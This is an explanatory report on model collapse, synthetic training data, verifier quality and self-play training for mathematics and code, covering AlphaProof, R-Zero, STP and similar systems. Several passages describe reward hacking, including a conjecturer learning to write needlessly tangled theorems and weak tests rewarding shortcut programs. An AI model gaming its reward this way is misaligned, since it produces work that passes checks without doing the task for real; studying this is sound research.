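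When each model in a chain trains on the previous model's output, information is lost mainly through sampling. Suppose a fact turns up in one document in a million, and a model generates a million documents for its successor. The chance that the fact appears in none of them is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. If that happens, the successor cannot learn the fact or pass it on. Nothing in the chain restores lost material, so variety can only shrink. Shumailov and colleagues proved that such a chain ends with one output repeated forever, even if every model fits its data perfectly. Real models also make fitting errors, which add to the loss.

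How fast this happens depends on the amount of data. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) derived the speed for a family of simple statistical models. The simplest case amounts to a model that estimates a coin's share of heads from M tosses, then generates the next M tosses itself. Each estimate is right on average, but the errors accumulate until the share drifts to 0 or 100 percent, where it stays. By their equations, half of the expected variety is gone after about 70 generations with 100 tosses per generation, and after nearly 700,000 generations with a million tosses. Common material can therefore survive for many generations in large datasets, while rare material starts to vanish in the first.

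Shumailov and colleagues also tried the process on text. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every 64-token block, and fine-tuned the next model on those continuations. Perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, was 34 for the model trained on the real articles and 20 to 28 points worse after training on generated text. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for the likeliest continuation and probably sped up the narrowing of their output.

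In a second version, each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original articles. The damage was then minor.

### What happens when developers keep the human data

The proofs of collapse assume that each generation's output replaces all earlier data, but developers have no reason to train that way. Tramel (2026), an NVIDIA researcher, raises this objection in the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* and describes synthetic data, which developers mix with the original data, as "a multiplier on real data".

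*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares the two policies mathematically, using a chain of simple regression models. The error on fresh test data rises with every generation if new data replace old, but stays below a fixed bound if the data accumulate. The tenth batch is a tenth of an accumulated pool, so its random errors move the fit a tenth as far as they would under replacement and add a hundredth as much squared error. The total therefore grows like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65, while under replacement it grows like 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which has no limit.

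Training on an accumulating pool of data takes more compute with every generation. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues studied the less compute-intensive policy of keeping all the data but training each generation on a fixed-size sample of it. Performance still declined, though slowly.

Compute can partly replace the original data by generating larger synthetic samples, but this only preserves what the first generation of the model learned. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) gives an example in which each generation learns only from the one before, but from a larger sample. The final estimate stays close to the truth if sample size grows faster than the square of the generation number, while growth only slightly faster than linear is too slow. At the sufficient rate, the hundredth generation would need over 10,000 times as much data as the first.

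Jangjoo and colleagues found that, in simple models, one real data point per generation could be enough to prevent collapse, however many machine-made points were added. Some forms of regularisation could also prevent it, though not in every model they tried. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and says the group hopes to test larger networks next. A model that avoids collapse can still be inaccurate, however. In Jangjoo and colleagues' formula, the number of real points per generation determines how far the model drifts from the truth, and adding machine-made points doesn't bring it closer.

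According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Dohmatob and colleagues proved in 2024 that a synthetic share as small as 0.1 percent can stop a model from improving. This much harsher conclusion is compatible with the result on accumulating data, because an error can stay below a bound without ever falling to zero. For example, if one thermometer in a thousand reads 10 degrees too high, the average reading will be 0.01 degrees too high, and adding more thermometers in the same proportion won't change that.

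A floor that low would hardly matter at first. But it rises with the synthetic share of the data, and that share must keep growing if compute is to keep outgrowing human-provided data, so a developer who trained on unfiltered output would eventually hit the floor. The proof does not cover training in which a verifier removes the bad readings.

The newest papers disagree. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still holds that a small proportion of synthetic data can set off a collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. That may be true of a chain of models whose original data has been discarded, but a developer who kept the data can train again. *Context Collapse* reports the complaint that researchers use "model collapse" for several different failures, which explains part of the disagreement.

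A 2026 study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* tries to slow model collapse by changing the training objective. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reports that the method gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts with great confidence, so training concentrates on less common material. Models could then tolerate more than 2.3 times the proportion of synthetic data before showing signs of collapse. The method can't restore information that has already been lost.

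Reasoning training differs from the chains in these proofs because the problems and answer keys stay the same from round to round, some methods restart from the original pretrained model each time, and a verifier removes most of the errors. The narrowing can still occur because a verifier checks whether solutions are correct, not whether they are varied. In ByteDance's *DAPO* experiments, for example, the attempts became nearly identical.

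### How good the verifier has to be

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments by Feng and colleagues, among others, in which a verified subset of synthetic data worked far better than unverified synthetic data and, in some settings, better than the full human-written dataset. The benefit of filtering depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers and how often the model's answers are right before filtering.

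Suppose a model is right 10 percent of the time, and its verifier accepts every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 are right and 900 are wrong. The verifier accepts the 100 right ones and 45 of the wrong ones, so 69 percent of the kept set is correct. With no false acceptances it would be 100 percent. In general, if r is the share of attempts that are right and f is the share of wrong attempts that the verifier accepts,

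share of kept solutions that are correct = r / (r + (1 − r)·f)

| Wrong attempts accepted | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 10% of the time | Model right 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99% | 92% | 50% |
| 5% | 95% | 69% | 17% |
| 10% | 91% | 53% | 9% |
| 20% | 83% | 36% | 5% |
| 50% | 67% | 18% | 2% |

A verifier that is good enough for easy problems can be useless for hard ones. If it accepts 5 percent of wrong answers, the answers it keeps are nearly all correct when the model succeeds half the time, but mostly wrong when the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Training has to move on to harder problems as the model improves, so a verifier with a fixed error rate can come to limit further improvement. False rejections are less serious. If a verifier rejects half of the right answers but never accepts a wrong one, every answer it keeps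 is correct, and collecting the same number of them takes twice as much compute.

Whether later rounds improve accuracy depends on the kind of mistake the verifier makes. If its errors are random, another round helps. A model that learned to reproduce the kept set in the example would be right 69 percent of the time, and the same filter would make its next training set 98 percent correct. If the verifier instead always accepts one particular type of wrong answer, then after the first round the model produces only right answers and wrong answers of that type. The filter now rejects nothing, and accuracy stays at 69 percent in every later round. If these wrong answers are easier to produce than right ones, reinforcement learning may well favour them, which is the reward hacking that DeepSeek tried to avoid.

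### When the model is its own verifier

A developer without an answer key can ask the model to judge its own attempts. This adds no outside information, so any gain has to come from computation. The method can work because judging an answer is often easier than producing one.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) calls the size of this advantage the generation-verification gap. A model attempts a set of problems, scores its own attempts, and keeps those it scores highly. The gap is the average accuracy of the kept attempts minus the average accuracy of all attempts. If the gap is zero, the model's selection is no better than random, and training on the kept attempts won't improve the model.

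The gaps measured on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, are modest. *Mind the Gap* reports them relative to how much the model could still improve. When Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models reasoned in writing before giving a yes-or-no verdict, the relative gap was about zero for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 4.0 percent for the 7-billion model and 3.4 percent for the 72-billion model. When the models gave their verdict as a multiple-choice answer instead, the gap was 7.5 percent for the 7-billion model and −6.1 percent for the 14-billion model, which means that the answers the 14-billion model rated highest were worse than its average attempt.

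There is little reason to expect a model to be better at checking isolated facts than at producing them. For example, a model that has never seen an alloy's melting point can't recognise the right value among its guesses.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls what self-judgement can do "sharpening", meaning any process that shifts a model towards responses with a higher self-reward. The self-reward is a measure of the model's own confidence in a response, such as the probability it assigns to the whole response. In the ideal case, the sharpened model gives nearly all of its probability, on nearly every prompt, to the response that the original model rated highest.

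Training a model on the response it rates highest can improve it because that response may be hard to find. A model writes one token at a time, and a sequence of likely tokens doesn't always add up to the likeliest complete answer. The paper uses "hidden knowledge" to mean a model's ability to recognise a good response that it seldom writes. If the model writes that response once in a thousand attempts, finding it takes about a thousand attempts. After training on it, later users don't have to repeat the search.

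Sharpening is consistent with the data processing inequality, but it can make a model at most as accurate as its most frequent answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time and spreads its other answers over many wrong ones. If it sharpens towards its most frequent answer, it will be right every time. If it instead gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, sharpening lowers its accuracy from 30 percent to zero. An outside verifier removes this limit because it can reward a right answer that the model considers unlikely, as long as the model occasionally writes that answer.

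### How much one grade can teach

A right-or-wrong grade carries at most one bit. It carries that much only when the model is right half the time and either result is equally surprising. At a success rate r, the grade carries

−r·log₂ r − (1 − r)·log₂(1 − r)

bits on average, which comes to 0.47 bits at 10 percent and 0.08 bits at 1 percent.

A page of human writing holds far more information. A 500-word page is about 625 tokens. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their training runs, the unpredictable part of text is about 2.4 bits per token, so the page carries around 1,500 bits. Most of those bits are useless to a learner because they record arbitrary choices, such as which of two synonyms the writer picked. Finzi and colleagues estimated that only a tiny fraction of the information in text, chess records and images is learnable structure. If one percent of the page's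 information is learnable, that still leaves 15 bits.

The grade also takes more compute than the page. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek's, training on the page takes about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP. Writing and training on one 10,000-token rollout takes about 3 × 10^15, or about twenty times as much. Per bit, the grade takes about 30,000 times as much compute as the page, or 300 times if only one percent of the page counts. On a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, each bit takes another twelve times as much. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a lot of compute to bring in outside information, and it makes most sense once human text is running short. More detailed feedback reduces the compute needed per bit. For example, a proof checker that points to the first faulty line in a hundred-line proof can convey up to 6.7 bits.

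Repeated attempts at a problem don't keep adding outside information either. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so each holds at most ten bits, and a model can't learn more than that about the answer from its grades, however many times it tries. At ten bits each, the answers to DeepSeek-R1's 26,000 mathematics problems would total about 32 kilobytes. Even if each of the 5.3 million grades in R1-Zero's training had carried a full bit, they would have totaled less than 700 kilobytes, about the size of a long novel in plain text.

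Yet R1-Zero's AIME score rose about fivefold, and the grades can't have contained enough information to teach it that much mathematics. Either the base model already had most of the mathematical ability it needed, as the sharpening account would suggest, or it found new methods during its attempts and the grades only determined which ones it kept. Both explanations fit the theory, and only experiments can show how much each contributes.

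## Systems that make up their own problems in games, mathematics and code

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with a randomly initialized network and never saw a human game. It played against itself, searching through possible continuations to find better moves than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game, which made the next search stronger. AlphaGo Zero surpassed earlier versions that had learned from human games. Because it had no base model, its skill cannot be attributed to earlier training on human data. *LongZero* (2026) traces recent attempts to train language models without human data back to AlphaGo Zero.

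Go makes it unusually easy for a system to generate its own problems. The rules are fixed and short, and a program can score a finished game without error. The learner plays against itself, so its opponent improves exactly as fast as it does. Two equal players each win about half their games, so every result carries close to a full bit of information however strong the program gets, whereas a model soon runs out of useful problems in a fixed mathematics set.

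Go also has a single starting position from which play can reach all the others. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that theorem proving has no such position. Training therefore needs a continuing supply of theorems to prove.

### Geometry from random figures

*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a plane geometry system trained on theorems and proofs that were generated without using any human theorems. A program builds a random figure from a list of constructions, such as taking the centroid of a triangle. A deduction engine then applies geometric and algebraic rules until it can derive nothing new. Each derived fact is a theorem, and the program traces it back to the premises and steps it depends on. Nearly a billion random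 sets of premises gave 100 million distinct theorems with proofs.

The engine alone fails on many olympiad problems because they need an auxiliary construction, a point or line that the problem doesn't mention. Trinh and colleagues extracted examples of such constructions from the same random figures. Suppose a fact about points A, B, C and H has a proof that uses points D and E, which aren't needed to state the fact. The program moves D and E from the problem to the solution, which then starts by adding them. About 9 million theorems had constructions like this. A language model trained from scratch on the synthetic proofs learned to propose new points, and the engine deduced the rest of the proof.

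AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), close to the level of an average gold medallist. Its deduction engine alone solved 14, or 18 with human-designed rules of thumb for adding points.

AlphaGeometry comes closer than any other result in olympiad mathematics to AlphaGo Zero's independence from human data. People supplied the deduction rules and the list of constructions, but no text, problems or proofs. More data helped only modestly. A version trained on 20 million theorems solved 21 problems, and the version trained on all 100 million solved 25. Random generation mostly produces easy theorems, and only about 50,000 of the proofs (0.05 percent) were longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on the test problems. The generator also doesn't adjust to what the model has already learned. The method needs a fast deduction engine for its subject,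 which plane geometry has. Even there, a quarter of the olympiad problems that Trinh and colleagues considered couldn't be expressed in the system's language.

### A million human problems, translated 80 million ways

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, covers much more of mathematics and needed much more human-provided data. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. Hubert and colleagues pretrained a 3-billion-parameter network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on some 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs. For reinforcement learning they needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so they had a version of Google's Gemini model translate about a million human-written problems into Lean. It translated problems in many different ways, producing around 80 million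 formal statements.

A wrong translation does little harm here because it is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. Lean certifies the result, so AlphaProof needs no answer key.

AlphaProof's main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip). At the chip's rated speed of roughly 9 × 10^14 operations a second, the run used at most about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. AlphaProof solved a growing share of unseen problems throughout the run. It also proved or disproved most of its training statements, so a much longer run would have needed new ones.

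When AlphaProof can't prove a theorem, a model can also create new problems by writing many variants of it, such as special cases and generalisations. AlphaProof then trains on these variants with the same reinforcement learning, which adapts the network to that theorem. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning.

Hubert and colleagues compared training on variants with searching longer, using past IMO problems and problems from the Putnam, an American university competition. Increasing the search budget 360-fold, from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours per problem, raised solve rates by over 10 percentage points. Training on variants added another 15 points, using hundreds of TPU-days per problem, several hundred times as much compute as the longer search. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore continued to raise solve rates by about as much as before, over roughly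 five orders of magnitude, with no new human problems. Few results come closer to decoupling compute growth from human-provided data, but the compute went into one theorem at a time, and Hubert and colleagues don't report whether a network adapted to one theorem gets better at others.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, it reached a silver-medal score after days of computation.

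### Programs as problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, brought self-play to general language models. One model takes two roles. As proposer it writes tasks, and as solver it attempts them, with Python checking both. Every task comes from a program, an input and the output that Python gives when it runs the program on the input. Take a program that sorts a list and returns the second item. With the input [4, 1, 3], the output is 3. The solver gets part of this and has to supply the rest:

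- In deduction, it gets the program and the list and must predict the 3.
- In abduction, it gets the program and the 3 and must find a list that produces it. Any list that works counts as correct.
- In induction, it gets several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and must write the program. Python tests the answer on pairs that the solver hasn't seen.

Python rejects a proposed program if it crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs on two runs.

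The solver earns a reward for correct answers. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's pass rate r:

reward = 0 if r is 0 or 1, and 1 − r otherwise

If the solver attempts a task eight times, the proposer's reward is 0.875 for one success, 0.5 for four and 0.125 for seven. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty, but the reward is highest for tasks that the solver can barely do. It also depends only on difficulty, so a pointless task gets the same reward as an instructive one with the same pass rate.

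With this approach, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B improved from 27.5 to 38.4 percent on average across six mathematics benchmarks, although its training tasks were all about code. Other groups had trained the same base model on curated mathematics problems and reached 38.5 percent with 8,500 problems and 41.6 percent with 57,000. In this case, self-made programming tasks improved mathematics performance about as much as several thousand problems from people. The version of the model specialised for code did better still, averaging 50.4 percent across coding and mathematics, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size trained by reinforcement learning without worked solutions.

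Stronger base models gained more. Among the coding models, the one with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points, the 7-billion model 10.2 and the 14-billion model 13.2. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which started out much weaker, gained only 3.2. Zhao and colleagues took the trend as a sign that scaling up would help. One would also expect this trend if self-play mostly brings out ability the models already acquired in pretraining, and the experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

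Zhao and colleagues say that they used "zero data", which is true of the reinforcement learning. Their only example was a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say that even this was unnecessary. But the model had already learned Python and mathematics from an enormous amount of human text.

### When the solver also supplies the answer key

Python can't check the answer to a question in ordinary language. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used no outside verifier. It started with two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver tries each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, which training treats as correct. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers match the label. In each round, Huang and colleagues generated 8,000 candidate questions, kept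 those with three to seven matching answers, and trained the Solver on them.

Three rounds raised the mathematics average of Qwen3-4B by about 6.5 points. The fourth made the model worse. Meanwhile the labels deteriorated, according to a check in which Google's Gemini supplied the reference answers:

| Round | Labels correct | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 |
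| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 |

A separate check against GPT-4o gave higher figures, but they also fell, from 79 to 69 to 63 percent over the first three rounds. Both checks depend on another model's answers being correct.

The reward makes this decline hard to avoid. The Challenger is trained to write questions that split the Solver's vote, which are also the ones where the majority answer is least reliable. A question can split the vote because it is hard or because it is badly worded. The questions did get harder. The first-round Solver matched GPT-4o's answers on 59 percent of first-round questions but only 47 percent of third-round ones.

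Bad labels don't fully explain the later drop in performance, though. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round, when 71 percent of its labels were right. The 4-billion model peaked when more than half of its labels were wrong. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models also lose variety by training only on their own output, as in model collapse. If a model can improve by training on labels that are mostly wrong, part of the early gain probably comes from something other than learning correct answers, such as learning a format and style of reasoning that suits the tests.

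Using a single model for both roles gave worse results. The share of its labels that were correct fell from 63 percent in the first round to about a third by round three, and its score declined from the first round onwards.

Later systems show the same pattern. *VisPlay* (2025), which applies the idea to questions about images, reports that label accuracy fell from 72 to 61 percent. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a system that records why the solver makes mistakes and uses that record to guide new questions. Its average mathematics score rose for five rounds, to 72.3 percent, then slipped to 71.4 by the seventh. Without that guidance, the average peaked at 69.5 in the third round. Label accuracy, measured this time against human-verified answers, fell from 83 to 65 percent over five rounds without guidance. Using the record of mistakes raised it to 72 percent on the same fifth-round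 questions.

### Conjectures just within reach

A proof checker such as Lean removes the labelling problem because it rejects a wrong proof however many times the model repeats it. The difficulty is finding theorems that the model can prove. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, measured this difficulty in ordinary training on a fixed set of statements. A model that had proved about 11 percent of the statements generated 2.5 million attempted proofs for the rest, and only 131 of them, or about one in 19,000, were correct.

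Their remedy was to have the same model write easier theorems. As conjecturer, the model gets a theorem it has already proved, the proof, and a lemma (a smaller result) used in that proof, and writes a related statement. As prover, it attempts both the new conjectures and the statements still unproved. The conjecturer then trains on the conjectures that the prover proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. The proof must also use the lemma, which keeps the conjectures relevant. Under these rules, the prover succeeded on at least 47 percent of the conjectures.

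After 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, the system had proved 28.5 percent of LeanWorkbook, a large collection of formal problems. The best earlier result, from training on the fixed set alone, was 13.2 percent. That comparison overstates the benefit of self-play if the earlier system also started from a weaker model. Dong and Ma ran a fairer test in Isabelle, another proof checker. They took several checkpoints from one self-play run and continued each one both with self-play and, separately, with ordinary training. Self-play made better use of the additional attempts each time.

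The resulting prover was still weak on hard problems. It solved 8 of 644 Putnam problems with 3,200 attempts at each.

### Why self-play levels off

Self-play with language models has stopped helping after a while, even with a perfect verifier, although a conjecturer that never runs out of problems should let training continue indefinitely. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, including Dong and Ma, 2026) contains the most careful long runs so far and traces this plateau to the conjecturer's reward.

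When the reward depends only on the prover's pass rate, the conjecturer eventually learns to write theorems that are hard because they are messy. In one run, over 80 percent of the generated theorems had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10 percent of the human-derived problems they were meant to help with. Conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the normal length. An "A or B or C" statement is true if any one of its parts is true, so extra clauses can make it harder to handle without requiring any new mathematics. The prover learned less from these problems, even though it had more of them. This is reward hacking again, but by the conjecturer, and Lean can't prevent it because the theorems and proofs are valid.

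Bailey and colleagues add a third role, the Guide, to the conjecturer and the solver. All three start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained extensively on Lean. The goal is to solve as many as possible of 3,323 fixed problems. Each round goes like this:

1. For every target problem still unsolved, the conjecturer writes one simpler theorem that should help with it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks them.
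3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts.
4. The conjecturer trains on a reward that multiplies a difficulty score by the Guide's score.

The difficulty score is 1 − s, where s is the solver's pass rate, but it drops to zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 percent of the round. The Guide rates a theorem's relevance to its target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it has redundant premises (0 or 1). Its score is

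relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with zero as the minimum, and with an automatic zero for complexity of 3 or 4. A theorem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundant premises scores 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the conjecturer's reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, before rescaling within the batch. A tangled theorem with the same pass rate gets nothing.

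The gains lasted much longer than in R-Zero. The number of solved targets was still rising after 200 rounds and 8 million attempts. The best ordinary reinforcement learning, with no generated problems, solved 59.5 percent of the targets in 4 million attempts, leaving 1,346 unsolved. Self-play solved almost 10 percent of those, or roughly 130, though it had twice as many attempts.

To estimate where the gains would end, Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of targets solved:

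R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the number of attempts, R₀ is the starting share, C_mid is the midpoint of the rise, and B is its steepness. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited attempts. For the full system, A was 67.1 percent, which Bailey and colleagues put 7 percent above the ceiling for ordinary reinforcement learning. On this fit, about a third of the problems would stay unsolved however much compute the system used. Some of them may be unprovable, because one model translated the problems into Lean and another screened for faulty ones. The estimate also depends on the length of the run, and leaving out the last 30 percent of the data lowered the ceiling by 1.6 percent.

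Removing the Guide lowered the fitted ceiling by 1.6 points, to 65.5 percent. That drop is barely larger than the fit's 1.1 percent uncertainty, although the full system was ahead at every point in training. When the conjecturer also no longer started from the unsolved targets, it still wrote plenty of difficult theorems, but the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the benefit therefore came from aiming the new problems at targets that people had chosen.

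When the conjecturer didn't learn, the solver soon mastered everything the conjecturer wrote, and the system ran out of useful theorems. A pipeline in which a fixed teacher writes the problems could run out of useful ones in the same way.

The solver can also cause a plateau. When Bailey and colleagues tried a training method close to GRPO, which was used for DeepSeek-R1, the solver's attempts became nearly identical, so it solved each problem either every time or never. The conjecturer earns no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the training method ended up working no better with self-play than without it.

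In one of the paper's headline results, the small model eventually solved more of the targets than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover, but it had about 1,600 attempts at each target over 200 rounds, while the larger model had four. The targets were also part of the training, so the solve rate doesn't measure ability on unseen problems. Nobody has shown what this kind of self-play does at the scale of a leading model. The paper's six billion generated tokens on a 7-billion-parameter model come to at most about 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP, some 300,000 times less than a run of 10^26 FLOP. Even STP, with 51 billion tokens, used at most about 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

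In theory, growth could continue for much longer. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, model mathematics as a network of theorems in which the conjecturer moves from proved theorems to their neighbours. If the network is well connected and the prover meets certain assumptions, the number of proved theorems can grow exponentially, but none of these theorems has to be important. Chen and Li propose a measure of diversity that the conjecturer can maximise to counter the same drift towards artificially complex theorems.

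### What people still supplied

The systems differ greatly in which human inputs they eliminated:

| System | Text | Problems | Worked solutions | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | None | None | None | Rules of Go |
| AlphaGeometry | None | None, but a list of constructions | None | Deduction rules |
| AlphaProof | 300 billion tokens, plus Gemini's training | About 1 million | 300,000 proof steps | Lean |
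| Absolute Zero | Pretrained model | One trivial program | None added | Python |
| R-Zero | Pretrained model | None | None added | None (majority vote) |
| STP | Pretrained model | LeanWorkbook | Proofs from Mathlib | Lean |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Pretrained prover | 3,323 translated problems | None added | Lean and the Guide's scoring rules |

Only the systems confined to Go and plane geometry used no human text. *Learning Formal Mathematics* (2024) tried the same for formal mathematics more broadly, with an agent that started from a random network and a set of axioms and invented its own theorems. As Dong and Ma note, the agent worked in a simplified setting with a limited choice of proof steps, and it ran for only five rounds. Systems for anything resembling general reasoning still start from a pretrained model, which is by far the largest human contribution in the table.

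Bailey and colleagues developed the Guide's scoring rules by reading theorems generated during a long test run, identifying what was wrong with them and instructing the Guide to give such theorems lower scores. A few people did this once, and the rules then applied to every later theorem without further human work. Decoupling compute growth from human-provided data requires human input that can be reused in this way. But the Guide doesn't learn, and Bailey and colleagues expect that the hardest problems will require one that does, because what counts as a useful stepping stone changes as the solver improves.

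Human examples also affect how varied the generated problems are. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had several models write 1,000 tasks each and estimated how many distinct kinds of task they contained. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5 produced the most varied tasks, equivalent to about 12 and 11 kinds. Prompts that drew on a set of 175 seed tasks raised the figure to 29, more than the 20 in the seed set itself.

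Yu and colleagues also found that current work on self-play is concentrated in fields where a program can check the answer. They report results for two Qwen mathematics models trained with EasyRL, a semi-supervised method that reuses machine-labelled data in later rounds. Both models improved for three rounds, one from 37.1 to 40.3 percent and the other from 45.3 to 50.6 percent. Further rounds added little or made the models worse.

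## Experiments that add machine-made problems to a fixed human supply

In a simpler design than self-play, researchers have an already trained model write problems and don't train it further. They add these problems to a set that people wrote and test whether a second model learns more from the mixture than from the human problems alone.

In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on either 25,000 or 81,000 human coding-contest problems. The larger set hardly helped, and scores flattened early in both runs. They then added 20,000 synthetic problems to the 25,000 human ones without lengthening the training, so each problem was repeated less often. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, the model trained on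 this mixture scored higher than the one trained on 81,000 human problems overall and on the easy and hard subsets, but not on the medium one.

Adding synthetic problems to the 25,000 also improved the coding of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-32B. Both also got better at mathematics, which the training didn't cover, while Qwen3-8B stayed level or got slightly worse. All of these runs used 32 NVIDIA H100 chips, and each result is an average of two or three runs.

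Since the compute stayed the same, the experiment shows that synthetic problems can improve the results from a given amount of compute. It does not test whether they increase the gains from using more compute. The synthetic problems also had a different format from contest problems and had been filtered for difficulty, so the benefit may come partly from variety and filtering, not just from having more problems.

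### Fitting a problem to the student

The teacher in this method is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, set to reason at length. While it writes problems, the same model set to reason briefly plays the student. One of the published examples starts from a solved contest problem about dice:

1. The teacher reads the old solution and writes a new problem: count the ways to reach a given total with dice that show 2 to 6, ignoring order. For a total of 6 there are four ways (6, 4+2, 3+3 and 2+2+2). The student solves the problem in seven of eight attempts, a pass rate of 0.875.
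2. The teacher sees the pass rate and some of the student's programs. The rate is above 0.65, so the instructions ask for something harder.
3. The teacher adds a limit on the number of dice. With at most two dice, 2+2+2 no longer counts and the answer is three. A correct program now has to keep track of the number of dice as well as the total. The student solves this version in two of eight attempts, a pass rate of 0.25.

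In the main experiments, the student attempted each problem 32 times and the teacher revised each problem over six rounds, making it easier if every attempt failed. This produced about four times as many usable problems as asking the teacher for the same number of unrelated problems.

The answer key comes from running the teacher's own program on a few inputs, so it always agrees with the program, but the inputs can be a poor test. In another published example, the problem is to decide whether a list of jobs with deadlines and dependencies can finish in time. The expected answers shown are all "True", and the student passed eight times out of eight, even though one of the student's programs just added up the running times and compared the sum with the limit. The filter dropped this problem because it removes any with a perfect pass rate, but an equally weak test on a harder problem would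 reward shortcuts.

Sancaktar and colleagues also compared three sets of 3,036 synthetic problems that differed only in difficulty. Problems that the student solved about half the time worked best. With easy problems, the student improved quickly at first and then overfit. With hard ones, it learned slowly because it rarely solved them. Training on chains of easy, medium and hard versions of the same task was only marginally better than training on unrelated problems of matching difficulty.

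### Restarting a run that had stopped improving

Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Goose*, did raise compute. They started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already gone through more than 20,000 H100-hours of reinforcement learning on 136,000 problems. Only about a quarter of those problems still gave a mixture of right and wrong attempts. The researchers trained it for another 1,100 hours, either on the old problems or on the old problems plus new synthetic tasks:

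| Subject | Gain with old problems only | Gain with synthetic tasks added |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.63 points | 2.71 points |
| Coding | 0.95 points | 2.12 points |
| Science | 0.13 points | 3.48 points |

The new tasks came from text that no program could grade, such as olympiad proofs on a web forum and worked answers in science textbooks. GPT-5 removed an important passage from each text and wrote plausible but wrong replacements, and the model had to pick the original. In one task, GPT-5 deleted the first equation from a textbook answer about adding ammonia to copper sulfate, and the model had to choose among equations that differ in which ions form. This method turned a large body of text into 700,000 tasks with known answers.

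The human supply was not really fixed, because the forum and textbook collections held over a million questions and answers that the earlier training had not used. Golden Goose makes it possible to use text for reinforcement learning that was previously useless for that purpose. Training can then draw on more of what people have written, but it still depends on human writing.

About 70 percent of the new tasks gave mixed results, but the multiple-choice format inflates that number. With nine options and 16 attempts, a model that guessed at random would get mixed results on 85 percent of tasks. The benchmark scores are better evidence because most of those tests aren't multiple-choice.

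A stronger model, Qwen3-4B, ran out of useful problems sooner. It stopped improving after about 300 steps on the old problems, compared with over 2,000 for the smaller model. By then, its mathematics average had risen from 68.2 to 71.7 percent. Another 156 steps on the old problems lowered the average to 70.4 percent, while 270 steps with the synthetic tasks raised it to 73.8 percent.

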